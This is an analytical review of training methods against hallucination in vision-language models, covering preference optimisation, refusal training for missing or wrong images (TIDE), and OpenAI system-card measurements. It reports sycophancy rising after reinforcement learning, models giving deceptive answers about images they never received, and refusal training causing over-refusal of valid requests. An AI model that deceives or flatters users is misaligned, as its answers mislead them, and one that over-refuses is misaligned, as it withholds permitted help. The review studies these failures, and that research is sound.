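Bunny's large improvement came with an eight-point loss of coverage, which Wang and colleagues call minor. Invented objects fell from 9.8% to 4.9% of its object mentions. Together with the coverage figures, this implies that mDPO removed very roughly 58% of the invented objects and 11% of the real ones. That is a good trade-off, although greater caution alone could explain part of the improvement. LLaVA-1.5 provides better evidence of grounding, because its hallucination rate on AMBER fell by ten points with no loss of coverage.

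Plain DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 57% to 65%. The increase amounts to only seven or eight questions, so it could be chance. On Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of 300 photographs, plain DPO helped the same model slightly, lowering CHAIR-s from 54.7% to 49.0%. Overall, DPO on these pairs seems to have had no dependable effect.

In tests that removed one term at a time, the image comparison accounted for most of the drop in hallucination. Bunny's CHAIR-s on Object HalBench was 44.3% with plain DPO, 40.3% with the anchor added, 34.3% with the image comparison added and 27.0% with both.

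About half of Bunny's overall gain on MMHal-Bench came from the 12 questions with a false premise. Its average rating on them rose from 0.83 to 1.50 with DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO. But its rating on questions about attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08.

### Two answers under two images

The image comparison in mDPO wrongly drops the normalizing term Z from its loss. Z cancels in DPO because both answers share an image, but mDPO compares different images, so Z(V, Q) and Z(V′, Q) differ. Leaving out this difference gives each training example an unknown error in how far apart the two rewards should be.

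Liu, Song and colleagues avoid this with symmetric preferences, in a method called SymMPO. They match each photograph with the most similar one in the data set and write a correct answer for each. If one photograph shows two dogs and the other shows three, the model should prefer "two dogs" to "three dogs" for the first and the reverse for the second. Each comparison uses a single image, so Z cancels again. If a model ignores the images, strengthening its preference for the correct answer in one comparison weakens it equally in the other, so the combined loss can't fall below its starting value of 1.39. SymMPO also keeps the ordinary DPO loss and an anchor, and it encourages the two preferences to be equally strong.

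The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same 21,400 image-and-prompt pairs, which makes this a useful check on mDPO as well:

| Training | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object | AMBER, yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.2% | 56.5% | 71.8% |
| DPO | 49.0% | 12.9% | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 50.0% | 19.9% | 80.6% |
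| SymMPO | 42.7% | 19.5% | 82.6% |

SymMPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench is six questions. Its gain in yes/no accuracy is more convincing, though mDPO achieved most of it. Plain DPO did best of the three on descriptions, but these results don't include coverage, so DPO may have just made the model say less. Liu, Song and colleagues attribute SymMPO's weak performance on detailed description to their captions, which cover the main objects and the overall scene but are unreliable on fine detail. They list this weakness as a limit of the method, along with the extra computation needed to write an answer for the second image in each pair.

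DPO worked much better here than it did for Wang and colleagues, so its failure on the Silkie pairs doesn't mean it fails in general. The studies differed in many ways, including the source of the answers. Silkie's came from 12 other models, whereas Liu, Song and colleagues built theirs from claims that LLaVA-1.5 itself had made.

### Learning from the model's own answers

There is a theoretical reason to train on a model's own answers. In the formula for the best model, training only reweights the answers the starting model already gives. If the starting model gives an answer once in a billion attempts, making that answer a thousand times more likely only raises it to once in a million. A polished description by a person or a stronger model may well be that unlikely.

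*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second argument for why outside data help less. Suppose a photograph shows a knife, and the model gives "fork" a probability of 40% and "knife" 30%. If the target answer, written by someone else, uses the word "cutlery", training makes "cutlery" more likely but leaves "fork" ahead of "knife". The proof covers a simplified case where only the model's last layer learns. It doesn't apply to the target word, which can overtake the error, and it leaves out the rejected answer, through which DPO pushes errors down directly. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove that outside data can't help.

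Their experiment is stronger evidence. In the first round, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to prefer reference answers to its own hallucinated ones. In the second, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a classifier estimated the probability that each contained a hallucination. They trained the model to prefer the answer with the lowest estimate to the one with the highest. For comparison, they repeated the second round with reference answers as the preferred answers and changed nothing else.

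| Stage | CHAIR-s on Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 48.7% | 50% |
| Second round, reference answers preferred | 24.3% | 48% |
| Second round, own answers preferred | 13.7% | 34% |

The full method, which also gives more weight to pairs that are hard for the model to separate, reached 12.3% and 30%. On AMBER, it cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination by more than half, from 34.7% to 13.6%, while coverage fell from 51.6% to 48.6%, a fairly small loss for that reduction.

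Yu, Xu and colleagues warn that this approach is safe only if the preferred answers are free of hallucination, because training reinforces whatever they contain. They therefore discard any prompt for which all five answers pass or all five fail. Without this filter, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 65%, worse than the original model's 61%, even though the training set was nearly twice as large. The classifier was trained on 8,400 labels from DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that was given lists of objects instead of the images. It matched DeepSeek-V3's labels on 90% of new examples, but its agreement with human judgments could be lower.

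### Changing one detail of the picture

A model trained with cropped or substituted images can learn to spot the crop or the different drawing style without checking whether the answer fits. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the two images almost identical. If a rejected answer mentions a red umbrella where the real one is blue, an image editor turns the umbrella red and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The rejected answer is then right for the edited image, and the preferred one is wrong. Another model plans each edit and checks the result. This produced 19,453 usable pairs from about 21,400 originals.

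IC-VCO makes Z cancel by putting both images in the prompt with an instruction to answer about the first or the second. Because people normally supply a single image, IC-VCO also trains on single images, using the model's preferences from the two-image task to guide its single-image preferences.

The team retrained the earlier methods on the same edited pairs and averaged the results over five benchmarks. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 59.1 before training, 60.4 with DPO, 62.0 with mDPO and 63.4 with IC-VCO. LLaVA-OneVision, the newer model, scored 62.5 before training, 66.1 with DPO, 66.3 with the best earlier method and 66.8 with IC-VCO. Comparing images therefore helps, but plain DPO achieved most of the gain on LLaVA-OneVision.

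Deng and colleagues also tried to measure the harm from the mismatched Z. Training with a loss that had the mismatch scored 2.0 points lower than training with one that didn't on synthetic images, and 0.6 points lower on edited ones. The two losses also differ in whether they compare images or answers, so the mismatch may not account for the whole gap.

IC-VCO lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's accuracy on AMBER's questions about relations from 74.5% to 70.5%, while its accuracy on the existence of objects rose from 89.0% to 92.7%. Deng and colleagues think one reason is that only 828 of the 19,453 edits changed a relation. That explanation fits LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, which kept its accuracy on relations when trained on synthetic images. It fits LLaVA-OneVision less well, since that model's accuracy on relations fell with both edited and synthetic images. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge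 that the editing and checking models may introduce errors or bias, and that the method takes more computation.

### Costs to other abilities

Reducing a model's hallucinations isn't worthwhile if it becomes worse at everything else. Yu, Xu and colleagues list LLaVA-RLHF among methods applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B and report MMBench scores of 51.4% for LLaVA-RLHF and 64.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. This 13-point gap doesn't measure the effect of preference training, because LLaVA-RLHF didn't start from LLaVA-1.5. Sun and colleagues started from their own model, which took smaller images than LLaVA-1.5 (256 by 256 pixels instead of 336 by 336) and learned from about 220,000 instruction examples, a third as many.

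Five methods that did start from LLaVA-1.5-7B give a fairer picture:

| Method | MMBench | AMBER, object coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | 64.4% | 51.6% |
| HA-DPO | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| POVID | 64.5% | 50.1% |
| RLAIF-V | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| OPA-DPO | 65.7% | 45.5% |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | 65.5% | 48.6% |

RLAIF-V lost less than two points on MMBench, and the other four gained slightly. OPA-DPO had the highest score but lost six points of coverage. MMBench is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't measure whether a model describes less of an image after training.

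*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) revealed a more serious drawback. It introduced OPPO, another image-comparison method, which uses the model's own attention to enlarge the part of the image that a question is about. OPPO then trains the model to favour the right answer most strongly with the enlarged view, less with the original and least with a noisy copy. The paper tested OPPO and earlier methods on KIE-HVQA, which requires reading text in images and has long, detailed prompts.

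| Training | KIE-HVQA accuracy | TextHalu-Bench accuracy | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| DPO | 29.0% | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| mDPO | 27.8% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
| OPPO | 31.6% | 66.3% | 67.5% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the training made the model worse at handling long prompts, which they call a "mild instruction-following tax". "Mild" understates a loss of 27% to 36% of the right answers. The explanation is reasonable, though, because accuracy rose slightly on TextHalu-Bench, another test of reading text in images, and it should have fallen if training had damaged the model's ability to read. Rerunning KIE-HVQA with shorter prompts would test the idea. Until someone does, a steady MMBench score shouldn't reassure developers whose products rely on long instructions.

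The benefits are also smaller on stronger models. In the same study, OPPO cut the share of AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination from 40.4% to 14.9% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 21.1% to 19.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. DPO and mDPO reduced Qwen2.5-VL's share even less, to 20.5% and 20.8%. The team says it re-evaluated every method, but all four of its AMBER results for mDPO on LLaVA-1.5 match those of Wang and colleagues to the last digit, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

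### Agreeing with a false premise

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more agreeable. In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported this from UniHall, the question set behind their adaptive test. One part of it measures sycophancy, which here means going along with a false statement in the user's question. Alibaba's and Google's models come only as finished products in this comparison, but InternVL3.5 is available at four stages of training. These are the shares of sycophancy questions on which each version hallucinated:

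| InternVL3.5 | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 18.5% | 26.5% | 28.0% | 36.5% |
| 14B | 24.5% | 30.5% | 31.0% | 39.0% |
| 30B | 12.5% | 22.0% | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| 38B | 26.5% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 33.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the rate by 6 to 8.5 points in three of the four model sizes and lowered it by 2 points in the other. Another model, MiMo-VL, showed no clear rise, with 23.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 22.0% after reinforcement learning. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 questions and a standard error of around three points for each percentage. The scoring method matched human judgments on only 74% of answers. The pattern across three sizes is suggestive, but no single result is strong evidence.

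Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise in sycophancy to rewards for helpfulness, which may favour a full answer over one that corrects the user. The comparison can't confirm this, because it doesn't vary the reward. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation also raised sycophancy, by 5.4 and 1.8 points respectively when averaged over the four sizes, compared with 5.1 points for reinforcement learning.

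Preference training can also reduce sycophancy, as when mDPO raised Bunny's ratings on questions with false premises. The effect probably depends on whether the training data ever favour an answer that contradicts the question. Developers should measure sycophancy separately, because the overall hallucination rate can hide changes in it. In the 8B model, reinforcement learning raised sycophancy by 8.5 points but the overall rate by only 1.1.

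## Training a model to decline when the image is missing or wrong

Some questions falsely assume that the right image is attached. A doctor may ask about the fracture in an X-ray that failed to upload, or attach another patient's X-ray by mistake. The model should decline to answer, but models often give mirage answers instead, and ordinary fine-tuning can make these more frequent. In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues proposed TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), a method for training a model to decline such questions.

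### Why ordinary training leaves the problem open

Ordinary training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image when the question already predicts the answer, as Ahmed and colleagues' equation for the loss shows. The training data also pair every question with its own image, so the loss is the same whatever the model does with a blank or unrelated one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the image that usually accompanies such a question:

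p(answer | Q, no image) ≈ p(answer | Q, V*)

V* is the image that the training data make most likely for the question Q. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, so V* should too. Consistent with this, when Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each, diseases together outnumbered "normal" and no diagnosis, although those two were among the most common responses. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. The request for a diagnosis may also have encouraged the model to find a disease. The formula is an assumption about how models respond when the image is missing, and nobody has measured V* inside a model.

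### How TIDE works

TIDE has two stages. The first is meant to make ignoring the image costly. In theory, it takes the right image V₀ and some wrong ones, here V₁ to V₄, and compares how probable the right answer A is with each:

contrast loss = −log [p(A | Q, V₀) ÷ (p(A | Q, V₀) + p(A | Q, V₁) + … + p(A | Q, V₄))]

A model that ignores the image gives the answer the same probability with all five images, so the fraction is one fifth and the loss is 1.61. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.8 with the right image and 0.2 with each wrong one, the fraction is one half and the loss falls to 0.69. Ahmed and colleagues prove that when this loss is added to the ordinary one, the best possible model must use the image, as long as the image adds some information.

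The proof doesn't cover the version they trained. That version compares the model's internal representation of the question with its representations of the five images, doesn't use the answer, and changes only the projector.

Neither version can teach a model what to write when it has no right image. The second stage does this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each training question appears four times:

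- With its own image, the target is the normal answer.
- With an all-black image, the target is a statement that the image is blank.
- With a wrong image from the same field, such as another chest X-ray, the target is a statement that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.
- With an image from a different field, the target is the same statement.

The team used 3,000 questions, which gave 12,000 examples, and trained small LoRA adapters on the language model's attention weights.

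Because every question appears with both an answer and refusals, a model can't tell from the wording whether to decline. A model that ignored the image could do no better than give refusals a 75% probability every time. Its loss would be at least 0.81 bits per example higher than that of a model that could tell the images apart. In the earlier yes/no example of ordinary training, the difference was at most 0.47 bits.

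### What the test found

The questions came from ten fields, including chest X-rays, pathology, scanned documents and video frames. The team put questions that shared an image or had identical wording in the same set, either training or test. The test set had 1,000 questions, each asked with the same four kinds of image. The team trained ten open models, three of them with more than one seed, which gave 15 results.

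Mirage answers became rarer in all 15 models. The models gave them on 45.0–88.2% of the bad inputs before training and 2.9–18.1% afterwards. The team had already looked at 712 of the 1,000 questions during development, but the drop was as clear on the other 288, where the rates fell from 39.6–86.3% to 2.0–12.0%. All these rates are probably too high, because the model judge counts too many answers as mirages.

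The training also carried over to new material. When the team left one field out of the second stage and tested on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% when the full method was trained on all ten fields. The team also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMStar, which it had not used in training, and chose the wrong images by a different procedure. The mirage rate there fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the right images went from 56.3% to 56.7%.

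Averaging over all bad inputs hides a large difference between them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the main test, averaged over four seeds:

| Input | Response counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-black image | Mirage answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different field | Mirage answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same field | Mirage answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

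Mirage answers to wrong images from the same field fell by only about a third. In a hospital where most bad inputs are mixed-up X-rays, the 24.4% rate for these images is a better guide than the 9.4% average. Ahmed and colleagues had predicted that most of the remaining errors would be on these images, because the model has to compare the details of the image with the question instead of recognising that the image is black or shows a shop. The remaining errors were most common on chest X-rays, which look much alike. Responses to wrong images from the same field were also the hardest to label, with two annotators disagreeing on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 for black images.

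Learning to decline did not make the model better at reading images. The model's accuracy on HallusionBench, which uses edited pictures, was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error.

### Which examples matter

The team retrained the second stage alone on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples, then tested each version on 500 development questions:

| Training examples | Mirage, black image | Mirage, same field | Mirage, different field | False abstention | Accuracy |
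|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Right images and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% | 47.2% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |

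The version in the third row declined every black image, never declined a valid one, and had the highest accuracy in the table. But it gave mirage answers to more than nine in ten wrong images, a failure that testing only with blank images would miss.

The model in the last row learned to decline questions that the image couldn't answer, but it never trained on blank or wrong images, and its mirage rate stayed far above the original model's. For the wrong images, two randomly chosen training images worked about as well as one from the same field and one from another. The wording of the refusal made no clear difference either.

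These results cast doubt on the first stage, which is the centre of the mathematical argument. After the first stage alone, the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45.0% to 72.6%. Training with the contrast loss in the formula, instead of the simplified version, left the rate near its original level. After the second stage alone, the model gave mirage answers to 6.1% of bad inputs in the development test, compared with 6.0% in a run with both stages. On MMStar, both stages together did slightly better than the second alone (5.2% against 7.3%). The team didn't test the second stage alone on the other nine models, so the first stage may help some of them.

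The order of the stages also matters. Running the contrast stage last left Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a mirage rate of 50.9–57.6%, higher than before any training. The model still declined black images but no longer declined wrong ones. A developer who adds this kind of refusal training should repeat the wrong-image test after any later change to the projector.

### What declining costs

The four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images, and the seeds with the fewest mirage answers wrongly declined the most. InternVL3-8B was the worst case. One seed gave mirage answers to 13.5% of bad inputs and declined 6.2% of valid ones. The other gave mirage answers to only 2.9% of bad inputs but declined 44.3% of valid ones, and its accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 52.9% for the original model.

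Much of this variation comes from where each run's cut-off for declining happens to fall. The developer can move the cut-off after training by lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal. On the development questions, this reduced one seed's false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%. At equal false abstention, the mirage rates of that seed and another differed by at most 2.7 points, instead of 8.1.

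The right cut-off depends on how often bad inputs occur. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 uploads are bad, in the same mix as the test. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would reduce mirage answers from 45 to about 9 but increase refusals of valid images from about 260 to 1,470. That is roughly 34 extra refusals for each mirage answer avoided. A radiology department might accept this if a refusal only means checking the attachment, but few users of a receipt-reading app would.

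Some of those refusals replace wrong answers and so don't lower accuracy. In the main test, accuracy on valid images changed by between −1.3 and +5.6 points across the four seeds. But in the development test, ordinary fine-tuning on only the correct images raised accuracy by 7.2 points, while training on all four kinds of image raised it by 2.8. Teaching the model to decline therefore gave up part of the gain available from ordinary fine-tuning.

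Methods that leave the model's weights alone can match the drop in mirage answers, at a higher price. One is a separate check that compares the question with the image and blocks the answer if they don't seem to match. The team tested a version based on SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text fit together, and another that reads the model's internal activity. It also tried two prompts. These are development results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

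| Method | Mirage answers | False abstention | Valid questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE, both stages | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| SigLIP check | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Check of internal activity | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| Prompt to decline if unsure of the evidence | 7.0% | 38.0% | – |
| Prompt to judge the image first | 0.8% | 71.4% | – |

The original model answered 55.2% of these valid questions correctly, so TIDE lowered accuracy by almost ten points by this measure. The main test may have shown so little loss because it used a different grader. TIDE's advantage over the SigLIP check was clearer on other models. At the same rate of false abstention, TIDE had the lower mirage rate in 9 of 13 comparisons, and the SigLIP check had the lower rate in one.

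### Bad inputs the test leaves out

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that TIDE mostly covers the kinds of bad input it was trained on. In the main test, every blank image was completely black. A failed upload may instead leave the model with no image, a grey placeholder or half a photograph. For questions with several images, the team blacked out or replaced the whole set, so the test doesn't show what happens when only some images are wrong, such as when one page of a five-page contract comes from someone else's.

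The test also doesn't separate out cases where the image is outdated, such as last year's X-ray of the right patient or yesterday's screenshot of the right account. These images show what the question asks about, so only a date or a name reveals the mistake. If neither appears in the picture, training on images can't help, and the software around the model has to check the file.

Poor images are a partial exception, because the team did blur valid ones. After both stages of training, false abstention rose from 29.2% to 63.0% as the blur increased. Declining may be right when the detail is unreadable, but the figures don't separate those cases from questions the model could still answer from the blurred image.

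### Missing images in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a different approach to this problem. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks that the model could not complete and rewarded responses that acknowledged this. In some tasks, the company removed something important from the request, such as the image that the user was asking about. In others, it disabled the model's tools.

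To test the result, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv and counted the responses that its grader classed as deceptive. The rate was 87% for o3, the previous reasoning model, and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. With a broken web browser instead of a missing image, the rate fell from 61% to 11%. This is a large improvement in a widely used product, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training. The published results also don't cover wrong images, which were the hardest inputs for TIDE, or show how often GPT-5 declined when the chart was present.

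The improvement may not have lasted. GPT-5.2 tried to answer questions about missing charts more often than GPT-5.1 did, especially under strict format rules. OpenAI counted any attempt to answer in that comparison, so its figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 9%. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 put the format instruction first when it conflicted with declining. TIDE did better in a similar conflict. When Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, the trained model's mirage rate rose only from 13.9% to 15.6%, while the original model's doubled.

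At the same time, the overall rate of deception on ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. Missing images are presumably rare in that traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 has a failed upload, a model that gives a mirage answer in every such conversation adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

This matters because later system cards rely more on prompts that resemble what users send. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) both estimate deception from such prompts, and the GPT-5.5 card lists no separate test with missing images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) doesn't list one either, and its simulation of disallowed content excludes conversations with images.

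OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again includes tests designed to provoke deception, but they involve coding tasks and a broken search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the broken tool one-tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging because a broken search tool, like a missing image, leaves the model without its evidence. But a search tool can return an error message, whereas a wrong X-ray looks like a valid input.

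### Refusals tied to the question

Developers of text models use refusal tuning to teach a model to say that it doesn't know when it lacks knowledge. They typically find questions the model gets wrong and make "I don't know" the target answer. TIDE instead teaches a model to decline when it lacks evidence, even if it has relevant knowledge. For example, a model may know that bananas are usually yellow, but it can't tell the colour of a particular banana if the photograph is missing.

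Newer results on text questions show how much declining can help. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA's factual questions, without web access, o4-mini got 24% right and had a hallucination rate of 75%, while the small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. If both rates are shares of all questions, the newer model declined about half of them and was only two points less accurate. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions with missing information or no answer, the full reasoning version of GPT-5 declined only 53% of the questions it should have, compared with 44% for o3. This measure doesn't count questions that a model declined but should have answered.

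A model can also learn the wrong cue for refusing. If all the refused questions in a training set share a phrase, the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever that phrase appears. It would then refuse harmless questions that contain the phrase and answer bad ones that don't. The version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on unanswerable questions with valid images seems to have learned a wrong cue too. The text alone was enough to identify the questions it should refuse, and it kept answering questions about wrong images.

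Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests carries a similar risk. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this safety training often made models less helpful. OpenAI warns that training focused on refusals can be brittle when the user's intent is unclear. Since GPT-5, the company has judged whether the answer is safe instead of sorting requests into allowed and forbidden. It reports that this made models safer and more helpful, in comparisons with o3 and in controlled internal experiments.

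Even so, OpenAI's figures for biology questions show that over-refusal can return:

| Model | Unsafe responses to severe requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, unsafe responses almost disappeared, but refusals of harmless requests more than tripled. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on both measures, so the trade-off isn't fixed. These figures don't show what caused the refusals. They also concern dangerous requests, so they can't show how a model treats harmless questions about pictures.

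A developer can check whether a model is refusing because of a question's wording by asking each question twice, once with the right image and once with a wrong one. A model that declines both times is probably reacting to the question. The test set should also include harmless questions phrased like the refused training examples, and answerable questions about dark or blurred photographs, since the model may have learned to treat such photographs as blank.
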